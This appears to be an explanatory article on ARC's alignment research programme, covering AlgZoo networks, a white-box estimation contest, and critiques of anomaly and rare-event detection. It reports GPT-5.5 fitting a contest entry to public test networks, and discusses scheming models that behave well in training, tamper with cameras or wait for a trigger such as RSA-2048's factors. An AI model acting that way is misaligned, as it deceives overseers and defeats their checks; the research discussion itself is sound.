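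The advice could be a new random distribution from which the current weights look like a typical draw. At first this is the distribution that generated the starting weights. If training later made two neurons nearly identical, the new distribution could describe the second as a copy of the first with random noise. Such a distribution would also be a compressed description of the weights, because it would contain the pattern without every detail.

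ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated. A network might begin by applying a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse) to its own weights. The rest of the network's behaviour would then depend on the scrambled result, so a good description of the original weights might be no help. The advice would have to describe the result instead.

In May 2026, ARC could say what the inductive step was meant to do but had no algorithm for it. The analogy with proof by induction may make the remaining work seem smaller than it is, because almost everything that makes a trained network useful or dangerous appears after the base case.

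### AlgZoo

ARC had meanwhile been studying trained networks small enough for people to examine weight by weight. It released a collection of them, *AlgZoo*, on 26 January 2026, according to LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), a podcast of posts read aloud from the forum. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and were trained on simple tasks from four families. Some are transformers and others are recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time.

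ARC spent by far the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Given 3, 9 and 7, the right answer is the third position. A model with $d$ hidden neurons starts with all of them at zero and updates them after each number $x_t$:

$$h_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t).$$

After the last number, a third set of weights converts the values of the hidden neurons into one logit for each position, and the model's answer is the position with the highest logit. For ARC, explaining such a model means producing a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy on random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. ARC judges the estimate by whether it is as accurate as one obtained by sampling with the same amount of computation, or by the stricter standard of surprise accounting.

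| Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | How far ARC explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | About 99.99% | Fully |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less fully; roughly matches sampling |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partly; no adequate estimate |

With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC built an ideal version of the 10-parameter model by hand, with every weight set to $+1$ or $-1$, that finds its position by subtracting the inputs from each other. After the second number, one neuron holds $\max(0, x_1 - x_0)$ and the other holds $\max(0, x_0 - x_1)$. For the inputs 2 and 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0, which gives logits of 3 and $-3$ and the correct answer, the first position.

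The trained model does nearly the same thing. The pairs of inputs fall into six regions, and in each one the difference between the two logits is $a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$ for some positive $a_0$ and $a_1$. In four of the regions, ARC only had to check which coefficient is larger to prove that the model is always right. In the other two, the coefficients have to be equal, and they are, to within about one part in 2,048. The model can therefore go wrong only when the two inputs are almost the same. The geometry gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to find it.

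ARC counts about 40 bits of surprise in this explanation. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights accounts for 14, the four comparisons for 4, and the two near-equalities for 22. Producing the model through training probably required about 40 bits' worth of choices, so ARC considers its explanation complete.

Checking every region soon becomes impractical because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-parameter model, ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid repeating similar checks. This approach was roughly as efficient as sampling, though ARC is less sure that it fully understands the model. An estimate for a single model could be close by chance, so the researchers added noise to the weights many times and averaged the squared error over the resulting models. They also used what they learned to build an improved model by hand, with an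 accuracy of 99.99%.

This approach failed on the 432-parameter model because each of its 16 neurons can be on or off at each of ten steps, giving up to $2^{160}$ patterns to consider. The researchers looked for neurons with recognisable functions. One neuron approximately stores the largest number seen before the latest one (or zero, if they were all negative), and another stores how much the latest number raises that maximum. Three more help to calculate the maximum with one of the inputs left out, which is useful for finding the second-largest number. With 3, 9 and 7, the maximum is still 9 if one leaves out the 3 or the 7, but it falls to 7 if one leaves out the 9.

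A model built by hand on this principle reaches 99% accuracy, but it uses 22 neurons and the trained model has only 16, so the two can't work in exactly the same way. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its own version. ARC also had no way to account for the errors in its approximate descriptions, which get worse for the more complicated neurons. The researchers had learned facts about the trained model but could not use them to estimate its accuracy well.

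Sampling is hard to beat here because one run of the model takes only about 2,900 multiplications. A hundred runs estimate its accuracy to within about two percentage points, so a mechanistic method has to do at least as well with fewer than 300,000 multiplications. ARC set this as an open challenge and said it would regard a comparable result on most of the larger models in the collection as a major breakthrough. A good method should also work on five other models with the same design.

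Even the two successes are limited evidence for the programme. People found those explanations by studying the weights, much as other interpretability researchers do, and ARC describes the exercise as mainly a warm-up. The plan requires an algorithm that finds explanations automatically, using an amount of compute that stays in proportion to the amount used for training. AlgZoo does not show that such an algorithm exists, although testing one on the collection would take little compute.

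The problem was still open when Christiano returned. In August 2026, replying to a comment on *Returning to ARC*, he wrote that ARC could not yet succeed even for the simplest networks and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". This sounds more pessimistic than the January post, which claimed a full explanation of the smallest of the three models. He was probably applying a higher standard, since the same reply said that ARC wanted exhaustive explanations from methods that could scale to the largest models. In the 31 August talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still presented matching sampling on these models as a practical intermediate target, and called it "surprisingly difficult" to reach. By 12 November, ARC had posted no solution on its blog for the 432-parameter model or the two-layer networks.

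## A public contest and independent research

ARC's problems about random networks are precise enough for people to work on without knowing its wider plan. In May 2026 ARC put them to the public in the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest it ran with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. If outsiders can improve ARC's estimators, the programme depends less on Christiano or anyone else at ARC. However, AIcrowd lists Christiano on the contest's organising committee with Hilton and Wilson Wu, and the contest opened while he was working for the government.

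In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives two reasons for holding the contest. ARC was very confident that its algorithm for wide random MLPs, which gets worse as networks get deeper, could be much improved. It also wanted to see how far language models would get on a problem with a clear numerical score. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

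### The task and the scoring

A contestant submits a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates each neuron's average activation over normally distributed inputs. Only the estimates for the last layer count towards the score. AIcrowd changed the networks for each phase, as it announced in *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

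| Round | Neurons per layer | Layers | Operations allowed per network | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, from 28 May | 256 | 8 | 68 billion | None |
| Phase 1, 18 June to 31 July | 256 | 32 | 272 billion | $50,000 |
| Phase 2, to 17 October | 1,024 | 16 | About 2.2 trillion | $100,000 |

In every round, a program that used its whole computing budget for plain sampling could run the network about 65,000 times. The organisers used about 15,000 times as much computation, or roughly a billion runs, to produce the reference answers for Phase 1.

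The score is the mean squared error multiplied by the fraction of the budget used, and lower is better. The multiplier has a floor (0.5 in an early version of the rules, 0.1 in Phase 1), so that an inaccurate program can't win by using very little of the budget. Plain sampling gains nothing by stopping early, because halving the number of samples doubles the error and halves the multiplier. If a program exceeds the budget on a network, AIcrowd replaces its answer with zeros.

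Most of the prize money goes to the entries with the best scores. In Phase 2, the top three win $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000, and another $20,000 goes to the best algorithmic contribution. Phase 1 offered half as much in each category. ARC's staff choose the algorithmic winners at their discretion. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favour new mechanistic ideas over sampling, finely tuned constants and indecipherable code.

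### Sampling came out ahead in Phase 1

In the warm-up, the best entries seem to have combined ARC's own third-order cumulant propagation with small learned networks that took its estimates as inputs. ARC then quadrupled the depth, expecting this to reward deeper mechanistic analysis, but it had the opposite effect. AIcrowd reported in its Phase 2 announcement that the best Phase 1 methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling".

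AIcrowd's announcements don't give the number of entrants. The forum thread *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports one contestant's scan of 1,405 graded submissions, but a team could submit up to 50 a day. An update to the thread compares the public leaderboard before and after its last rescoring and matches 147 rows, which is a better guide to the number of entrants. The update is also the main source for the scores below, which are public scores on 50 networks and don't decide the prizes. jamesrahenry, a contestant, used a language model to digest other people's write-ups.

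| Phase 1 entry | Method | Score | Compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ednacob | Unpublished | $1.8 \times 10^{-8}$ | 35 times better |
| Team Puffi, first entry | Fixed input directions with a deductive correction | $9.1 \times 10^{-8}$ | 7 times better |
| kaileh57 | Fixed input directions | $9.7 \times 10^{-8}$ | 7 times better |
| Organisers' comparison | Plain sampling | $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | |
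| Team Puffi, second entry | Deduction only | $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2.6 times worse |
| keenanpepper | Learned, without sampling | $2.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | 3 times worse |

The two entries that used fixed directions rely on the networks having no bias terms, which means that doubling an input doubles every activation. A program can therefore account for the input's length exactly and average only over its direction. Both teams used a fixed set of 66,048 directions rather than random ones. The set has 129 groups of 256 mutually perpendicular directions, plus the opposite of each. Directions from different groups are within four degrees of a right angle, which spreads the set evenly. kaileh57 offered a computer-checked proof that, for infinitely wide networks, no other fixed set of that size with nonnegative weights could reduce the error by more than about 0.02%.

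This method needs hardly any randomness, but it isn't mechanistic, because it runs the network on thousands of inputs and treats them as typical of the rest, which Winer's rule forbids.

Deduction did help to correct estimates made by sampling. Team Puffi calculated the average activations at the ninth layer from the weights and compared them with the averages from its sample. The gap showed how unrepresentative the sample was, and the team used it to adjust the final answer, which reduced the error by 17.6%.

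ARC's algorithm did badly at this depth. Team Puffi measured the error of its third-order version at about 35 times that of the fixed directions. jamesrahenry compared sampling with a simpler deductive baseline and found that they performed about equally when each used as much computation as 512 runs. But the budget allowed 65,000 runs, and only sampling improves with more computation.

For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower "to make cumulant-propagation-style methods more competitive". The ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64. If the error grows as Wu and colleagues conjecture, this divides the error of third-order propagation by 512, while sampling gets the same number of runs as before. The change is reasonable, since ARC's theory is about wide networks. But a win for a mechanistic method would prove less in Phase 2 than in Phase 1, because the organisers chose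 the networks partly to make it possible, and the matching sampling principle is supposed to hold for deep, narrow networks too.

ARC's expectation was about the best possible algorithms, so Phase 1 doesn't refute it. One contestant, trim_qewas, tested how much better deduction could improve the score by giving a program the true means and covariances at every layer. It would have scored $5.5 \times 10^{-8}$, three times worse than ednacob's entry. With each neuron's true third and fourth cumulants as well, it would have scored about $8 \times 10^{-9}$, which beats that entry. So a method that tracks only means and covariances can't beat ednacob's entry, however refined, but one that also tracks higher cumulants might.

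Contestants also improved ARC's algorithm itself. Team Puffi's deductive entry keeps cumulant propagation up to the third order and adds a compressed substitute for the fourth. At each layer it rebuilds the fourth-order cumulants from at most four patterns in how the covariances vary, an idea the team took from cosmology. On 30 new networks it had 77% less error than ARC's third-order version and 48% less than the fourth-order version, while using about 1/200 of the fourth-order version's compute. Another contestant, pscamillo, found that multiplying the output of covariance propagation by 0.992 removes about two-thirds of its error. At 32 layers, this corrected output is as accurate as that of ARC's third-order algorithm and takes 1/500 of the compute. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, nobody has derived the 0.992 from the theory.

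These two results are the contest's most useful contribution to ARC's agenda so far, and neither came near the top of the leaderboard.

### Removed entries and the part played by AI

Two entries had scored far better than ednacob's, at about $10^{-10}$ and $1.5 \times 10^{-9}$. Plain sampling would need tens of millions of runs to reach their accuracy. Both entries disappeared from the leaderboard when AIcrowd rescored Phase 1 in August, and jamesrahenry found no public explanation. One of the two entrants reappeared in 32nd place with an ordinary score.

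Contestants had found at least two ways to get a misleading score. One was to fit a program to the 50 public networks. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed out an entry that used the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. The organisers replied that they also tested entries on 50 private networks and would decide the prizes on new ones. The other way was to exploit a fault in the software that counts operations. In some calculations it counted multiplications but not additions, which roughly doubled the computation an entry could use. The contestant mliston reported the fault and declared his own best entry invalid. It isn't known whether either trick explains the two missing entries. In Phase 2 AIcrowd banned all computation outside its counting software.

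Contestants used language models for a great deal of the work, though the organisers haven't measured how much. The update covers fourteen write-ups, and jamesrahenry says that everyone who wrote one disclosed using language models. One write-up listed Claude Opus 5 as a co-author. Andrei Bulzan, who wrote an 82-page report, said he had used billions of tokens and had not edited a line of code himself. Another contestant, violeta, left almost all the research, ideas and experiments to language models, and caught GPT-5.5 fitting an entry to the public test networks.

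At least four teams in the contest built the same complete set of 66,048 directions. Bulzan suggested that they may have converged because they were consulting similar AI models. If so, the teams did not work fully independently, and the contest is as much evidence of what ARC could get directly from AI systems as of the depth of outside interest. Christiano was planning to automate much of ARC's technical work anyway.

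### Results, and who would carry on

The final results were not out by mid-November. AIcrowd had planned to announce them on 1 October, but it extended Phase 2 and was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries when Phase 2 opened. According to a contestant's forum post, the winners were due to be announced on 15 November, and the Alignment Research Center had posted no results on its blog by 12 November. Winners have to release their code under an open-source licence, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*, or the money passes to the next team. If ednacob wins a prize, ARC will therefore see how the entry works. Its error is about a fifth of the error with fixed directions, so if kaileh57's proof is right, the entry probably adapts to each network's weights in some way. That would interest ARC even if the method relies on sampling.

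The contest has shown that ARC can state part of its problem clearly enough for outsiders to make progress on it within weeks. This is only weak evidence that the programme could continue without ARC, because ARC set the problem and judges the algorithmic prize, and contestants can compete without having a view about AI risk. Some contestants withheld their best methods while prize money was still available. A few wanted to work on the larger aim and asked for a contest on trained networks. ARC replied that this would be harder to design, because contestants could use a lot of computation beforehand to fit a predictor to the known kind of network and beat mechanistic methods that way.

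### Dunbar and Aaronson on wide networks

Academic work on ARC's questions does not depend on a contest. The best example is *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025). The two researchers, at the University of Texas at Austin, wanted a neural-network version of ARC's conjecture that any circuit with a certain very unlikely property has an explanation that a fast checker can confirm. ARC had stated the conjecture for random reversible circuits.

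Such a version needs random networks whose outputs on different inputs are close to independent, since otherwise a surprising pattern of outputs might not be much of a coincidence. Dunbar and Aaronson worked out when this happens. They consider networks with random normal weights, no biases, and a scale that keeps the size of the activations constant from layer to layer. As depth and width increase together, the outputs approach independence if and only if the activation function $\sigma$ is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs:

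$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}[\sigma(z)] = 0.$$

The function tanh passes this test. ReLU and GELU fail, but subtracting a constant from each makes them pass. For ReLU the constant is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4.

The proof follows the correlation $k$ between the activations that two inputs produce. Each layer changes $k$ to

$$\mathcal{C}(k) = \frac{\sum_m a_m^2\, m!\, k^m}{\sum_m a_m^2\, m!},$$

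where the $a_m$ are the coefficients of $\sigma$ in Hermite polynomials, the same expansion that ARC uses in cumulant propagation. The first coefficient, $a_0$, is the average of $\sigma$. If it isn't zero, then $\mathcal{C}(0)$ is positive, so even two unrelated inputs become correlated after one layer. With ReLU, a correlation of 0.5 rises to about 0.61 after a layer and goes on rising towards 1. With the shifted ReLU it falls to about 0.43 and goes on falling towards 0.

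This argument is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For finite ones, Dunbar and Aaronson use an approximation that drops terms of order $1/n^2$ in the width $n$, and they assume those terms stay small. Even then, the width usually has to grow exponentially with the depth. The result applies to extremely wide networks with random weights and does not cover trained ones.

Their version of the conjecture replaces the circuit with one of these networks. The rare property is that none of a given set of inputs makes every output negative. If the $n$ outputs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, a single input makes them all negative with probability $2^{-n}$, so a large enough set should contain some that do. A network with no such input in the set would be an outrageous coincidence, and under the conjecture a checker could confirm a reason for it. Dunbar and Aaronson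 don't take a position on whether the conjecture is true. If it is false, they expect networks that no one can explain to be common enough to appear inside real AI models.

They also report that Gay and colleagues proved in 2025 that the outputs of random reversible circuits are nearly independent. This result supports an assumption that was unproven when ARC posted its original version.

The paper does not bring a proof of the conjecture closer, but it moves the question from circuits to neural networks, the objects ARC cares about. It is better evidence of lasting outside interest than the contest, because Aaronson had his own grant for work on complexity theory and AI alignment. The grant came from Open Philanthropy, which had also funded ARC, so the work was independent of ARC's staff but not of its funders.

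## Researchers' judgements of the programme's chances

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, so he was there for Christiano's last months and the nine months after. He left because he no longer thought ARC's plan could work. With ARC's support, he explained why in three LessWrong posts between 30 April and 2 May 2025.

While working at ARC, Matolcsi volunteered to write public accounts of its plans. He never finished one, because he couldn't describe the plans in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu, who understood them best. He admits that he never completely understood their thinking and that his posts probably misrepresent some of it. That weakens his criticism, but it also shows that in 2024 a researcher could have been at ARC for fifteen months without learning the whole plan.

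The fullest reply in 2025 came from someone at ARC, probably Hilton, since the writer discussed what ARC's top priority should be and referred to Christiano in the third person. In June 2026 Winer wrote that Matolcsi's posts came too early to include much of what ARC considered central. Christiano replied later that year, after his return, and said that ARC now had bolder and more testable answers.

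### Whether explanations exist

According to Matolcsi, ARC's basic belief is that every surprising mathematical statement has an explanation which, in the right formal language, is not much longer than the statement. This is broader than ARC's conjecture about reversible circuits. ARC's researchers looked for such explanations for famous theorems and could nearly always find one. Matolcsi had doubts about a few, and thought the Hadamard conjecture might be a real counterexample.

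The Hadamard conjecture states that, for every multiple of four, there is a square table of that size, filled with $+1$ and $-1$, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The presumption of independence gives the opposite answer. For tables with 20 rows, multiplying the number of possible tables by the chance that all 190 pairs of rows agree in half their places gives an expected count of about $10^{-23}$, yet such tables exist. Mathematicians can construct these tables for many sizes, and nearly all believe the conjecture, but ARC could find no simple argument that covers every size. ARC therefore has to believe that either the conjecture is false or it has a simple explanation nobody has found. Matolcsi calls this an awkward belief to base an alignment plan on.

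None of the replies dealt with this example. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives a general answer by pointing to the record of mathematics and physics. A simulation of billiard balls might show them gathering at one side of the table, or a search algorithm might solve 99% of random problems when a first analysis predicted 1%. In essentially every such case, he writes, people eventually understood enough for their deductions to agree roughly with the experiment. The record is impressive, but it may make the belief look better supported than it is, because people choose problems they have some hope of explaining and remember the ones they solved. ARC also doesn't need the belief to hold for all of mathematics. A Hadamard table with no explanation would matter little to ARC's programme if everything that training puts into a network had one.

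### Facts that come from the data

Matolcsi worried most about what he calls empirical regularities. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people wrote the two words together. The reason for this is American political history, not anything in the network, so an explanation of the network has to accept it as a brute fact. But if ARC accepts too much as brute fact, it could also accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", and the explanation would be worthless. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which regularities to accept. He noticed that his colleagues often postponed their hardest questions until they could solve this problem, but were not working on it.

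In ARC's 2025 reply, a researcher named empirical regularities as one of the three objections they took most seriously, but proposed a more limited goal that might avoid them. This was to develop a formal framework for heuristic arguments far enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. The researcher thought such a framework would surely be useful for something, as a complete understanding of a network's internals would be. Matolcsi asked for a use that didn't require solving the problem of empirical regularities. After talking to others, the researcher agreed that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the problem, because any model worth worrying about has learned from real data. The only exception anyone had thought of was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, which they didn't find very compelling.

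A reader suggested making everything formal by having a second network generate the inputs from random numbers. Someone would then have to explain the second network's behaviour, because that network must also have learned from real data.

Christiano's 2026 reply was much more confident. In 2025 ARC had thought that some logical facts, such as the number of pawns a queen is worth, might have no explanation. He agreed that this was alarming, because honesty could then be a brute fact too. ARC has since dropped the idea and now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system. It also expects to predict how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning more accurately than playing out games would. Only facts about data from an unknown source remain brute facts, and among these ARC prefers the simplest set from which it can deduce the model's behaviour. "Obama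 follows Barack" is a simple fact that takes up a tiny part of the network, whereas "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so an algorithm that selects the simplest facts would not include it if simpler ones were enough to deduce the same behaviour.

This answers the objection as Matolcsi stated it, since ARC no longer needs to separate what deserves explaining from what doesn't. Christiano acknowledges that the change makes the agenda look much more ambitious, but he thinks it moves the difficulty to the earlier steps and makes the later ones far more plausible. ARC can no longer excuse a failure by calling something an empirical regularity, and it still can't explain small networks that have learned from artificial data, where the problem doesn't arise. He thinks that once ARC can explain those networks, it could test its approach to real data fairly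 quickly.

### Deciding what to explain

ARC wanted to limit the computing time for the search for explanations to a practical fraction of the time used for training. Matolcsi calls the problem of using this limited time well "capacity allocation". Suppose a model contains the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but no theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them. A search that rewards better explanations might therefore rediscover Newton's laws, which the model does not use, and run out of time before it reached anything dangerous.

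ARC had hoped that a catastrophe detector could guide the search. If the detector is a network attached to the model, the search could start from the detector's output and work back to the parts of the model that affect it. Matolcsi reports that much of ARC's theoretical work in his last six months assumed such a detector, but that nobody had a plan for working backwards from one.

A commenter who shared ARC's hopes replied in 2025 that training already solves the same problem of what to memorise and what to explain by a general rule. Gradient descent only lowers the loss, yet the resulting model memorises Obama's name and learns a general rule about falling fruit. The commenter argued that a good measure of explanations should divide facts in the same way, taking as basic only what the model takes as basic. A deceptive model's good behaviour would then not count as basic, because the model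 works out from its other goals that it should behave well.

Matolcsi was not persuaded. He answered that training does find a productive way to divide the model's capacity, but may still produce a scheming (deceptively aligned) model. The search for explanations, he argued, must reliably explain the scheming, even though this doesn't improve the model's performance or make the account simpler, without wasting effort on thousands of other things that don't affect performance either. He couldn't see what kind of measure would favour explaining the scheming and ignore the rest, and the analogy with training doesn't provide one.

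In a later reply, Christiano says that ARC used to imagine one estimator, $\mathbb{G}(X \mid \pi)$, with an explanation $\pi$ chosen for the quantity $X$, but now imagines a family of estimators, $\mathbb{G}_m(X \mid \pi)$, where $m$ is the amount of computation allowed. A network with a trillion parameters would have one explanation of about a trillion parameters, learned throughout training, which would have to work for any typical question about the network. (A very specific question that takes $n$ bits to state might need another $n$ bits of advice.) The explanation covers all the structure that training has added. It leaves out the endless unstructured details, and the estimator works out more of these as $m$ grows. Christiano concludes that ARC needs nothing like capacity allocation, because nobody has to decide which phenomena deserve explaining.

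The new plan removes the difficulty with Newton's laws, because a theory that the model doesn't contain is not part of its learned structure, and an explanation of limited size has no room for it. It is less clear whether the plan also answers the point about scheming. The machinery behind scheming is learned structure, so a complete explanation would include it, but ARC's test for an explanation, the matching sampling principle, does not require completeness. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe on one random input in a million. An estimator given as much time as 10,000 runs may have a squared error of up to about $10^{-10}$. If it ignores the scheming and answers zero, its squared error is only $10^{-12}$, so it passes. With time for 100 million runs, the limit falls to $10^{-14}$ and the same answer fails, but nobody can test an estimator with the running time needed for much rarer events.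 Christiano's reply therefore depends on the hope that an explanation learned for the whole model will include machinery that rarely affects the result.

He also concedes that the question of allocation arises again for facts about the outside world, since somebody has to decide which ones to learn. His rule is to learn whatever is needed to predict the model's training loss, because this should include at least everything the model could have learned from its data. This resembles the 2025 analogy with training, although ARC now relies on that analogy only for facts about the data. Christiano says this part of the plan has had less attention than the others.

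Matolcsi, who pressed the objection hardest, has not said whether the new account satisfies him. In his only reply, he gave thanks for it and said he was no longer close enough to the work to discuss it usefully.

### Tools, other agents and old models

Matolcsi raised further problems about what an explanation has to include. If a model uses a Python interpreter or a search engine, explaining its success requires mentioning that the interpreter works and what is on the internet. ARC used to answer that an explanation need only "know as much as the model knows", but Matolcsi never managed to make this phrase precise. Christiano's rule about predicting the loss gives it a fairly definite meaning. The explanation would include learned facts such as "typing an expression into the calculator gives the right result", in the same flexible form in which networks represent them.

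Explanations that appeal to somebody's goals are more troublesome. People expect to find food in a shop because competent employees have the job of stocking the shelves, and they don't need to know how the food gets there. Any short explanation of a world full of agents must include steps like this. But "a very competent AI wants the cameras to show the diamond, so they will show it" is equally true whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. The danger is the same if the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the work. Christiano agreed that ARC offers no guarantee for an AI that another AI builds. ARC aims only to align systems of the current kind, and would help automated researchers align their successors just as it tries to help human researchers. This limit is reasonable, but it leaves open how much of an explanation may rest on goals.

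A more practical difficulty is that explaining has to begin when training begins. A language model spends much of its training learning to predict the next word, long before anyone gives it a task, so the explanation has to be general enough at that stage to adapt to any later behaviour. Learning one explanation of the entire model, as ARC now proposes, fits this requirement better than explaining particular behaviours did. But a company might keep adapting a base model that it had trained years earlier without ARC's involvement. Matolcsi believed ARC accepted that this could be fatal to the approach unless the company trained a new model from scratch.

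### Anomaly detection

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (Matolcsi, 2025) covers the first of the two uses ARC intended for explanations. It addresses the problem ARC posed in 2022 of telling whether a diamond is still in its vault or somebody has tampered with the cameras.

The easier version, safe distillation, gives ARC a slow trusted model to compare with the fast untrusted one. Matolcsi never saw how the trusted model would help. If the fast model is a strong chess program and the slow one works through every possible continuation, they often choose the same move, but he could not imagine which parts of the program's network would correspond to which parts of the search. Without such a correspondence, the trusted model defines what an anomaly is but doesn't help to find one.

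The general version has to handle harmless surprises. In Matolcsi's example, a robber attacks with a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond stays in the vault, but for a reason unlike any in the training data, so an anomaly detector would probably raise a false alarm. Others at ARC accepted this but thought only outlandish events would cause false alarms, whereas Matolcsi expected one whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill. He added that it was hard to call this a real disagreement, because nobody had an algorithm whose behaviour they could argue about.

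ARC's proposed remedy relied on the fact that half-finished tampering looks incoherent. If the AI only does some of what it needs to do to protect the diamond, the diamond may be stolen, but all the cameras will agree about it. If it does only part of a plan to tamper, one camera may show the diamond and another an empty stand. A system could therefore predict what the cameras would show after various subsets of the AI's actions, and look for contradictions. Matolcsi thought this was a clever idea but had several doubts:

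- The connection with heuristic explanations was weak. Researchers could delete actions, or add noise to a model's activations, without any theory of explanation.
- A plan with 20 actions has about a million subsets, though a good search might not need to try them all.
- An AI that hires someone to do the tampering has taken only one action, and deleting it leaves a consistent picture. ARC hoped to delete parts of the explanation instead, but Matolcsi didn't know what should happen to the picture if somebody deleted "gravity is constant".
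- If a robber is tampering with the cameras and the AI is defending them, deleting half of the AI's actions also produces a contradiction, and an honest AI looks guilty.

ARC acknowledged the last of these as a weakness and had no solution to it.

Matolcsi's most serious objection concerns a scheming model that behaves well in training because this serves its long-term aims, then attacks its developers for the same reason. A broad definition of "the usual reason" would count the attack as normal, while a narrow one would set off the alarm all the time. He never understood why ARC thought there must be a definition in between.

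ARC's 2025 reply listed false alarms among the objections that worried its author most, and presented anomaly detection as a trial application that ARC might revise. ARC has since largely stopped working on anomaly detection. If Winer's plan succeeds, ARC can train against the probability of a catastrophe without deciding what counts as the usual reason. But ARC would still have to decide that to deal with any takeover that the catastrophe detector could not recognise.

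### Rare events

*Low Probability Estimation* (Matolcsi, 2025) considers ARC's other intended use. Suppose an explanation shows that a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about 8 prompts in a trillion. If they always occur together, they do so in one prompt in 5,000, which is 25 million times as often. The answer depends on how people write prompts, which no analysis of the model's weights can establish. ARC replied that it only had to estimate such a probability as well as the model did. Matolcsi thought this goal was reasonable but meant giving up the ordinary uses, because a model generally can't predict how often somebody will provoke it.

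Training could still aim to lower an estimate that isn't an accurate probability. Someone would then have to construct distributions of realistic inputs on which the model might misbehave, without being able to name a single input on which it does. The estimate would also have to be very reliable, or training would lower it without making the model safer. And a scheming model could wait for a signal that no constructed distribution includes often enough to matter. In Christiano's example, it waits until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published number too large for anyone to factor today. In its 2025 reply, ARC listed this problem third among the main objections, and Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

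He also doubted that the estimates could be made. A useful method would have to estimate, for example, how often a chatbot given ten random English words writes at least 100 words that end in a particular threat. He thought this was clearly impossible because there are so many unlikely routes to such an ending. In ARC's only experiment at the time, ordinary search had done better than a method based on the presumption of independence. In *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper* (2025), a reader asked about that experiment and was told that the results were early and inconclusive, but that nobody should count them in ARC's favour.

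This criticism is now partly out of date, because ARC's algorithm for wide random networks can deduce some probabilities too small to measure by sampling. ARC has nothing comparable for trained networks, and none of its results so far comes close to answering the question about the chatbot.

### Christiano's two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues that the programme is worth pursuing even though it will probably fail. He divides most current alignment research into three kinds: adjusting training so that models generalise well, monitoring and controlling models so that a takeover attempt would fail, and detecting misalignment. He thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over.

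He fears that the methods would all fail together. Capable models may learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers adjust the training details. People may become unable to recognise malicious behaviour even when an AI assistant points it out, because they can't tell real warnings from false ones. Detecting a problem helps only if somebody has a good response to it. Slowing AI development at that point would probably gain months or years, but conditions would be too chaotic for ambitious new research, so he wants another approach ready beforehand. He considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan.

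The plan depends on two uncertain assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely. On this view, a language model that solves most of a set of random mathematics problems is more complicated than a table of billiard balls but not different in kind. The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, and he gives this less than even odds. Mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and reliably explained them, which gives him some reason for optimism, but these were all simple enough for people to find. Gradient descent now finds far more complex phenomena, and ARC hopes that it could find their explanations too, if somebody knew how to set up the search. Christiano calls this a bold hypothesis about how the difficulty of finding and explaining phenomena grows.

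He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. There are three:

- finding explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently
- extending this to models trained on real data
- using the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't answer, such as how a model will behave in circumstances it never met in training

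If the second bet had a 40% chance of success, everything else, including finishing in time, would need about a one-in-four chance for the overall chance to be 10%. That one-in-four figure seems neither absurdly hopeful nor especially cautious, but readers can't derive it from the post.

Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would lower the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. With a 10% chance of success, this implies that success would remove at most a fifth of the risk compared with a world without ARC's work. He thinks very few other projects offer as much. He also sees a significant probability that, if ARC is going to fail, it will find out within 6 to 12 months, because it is now making a specific technical bet.

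### Readers' objections

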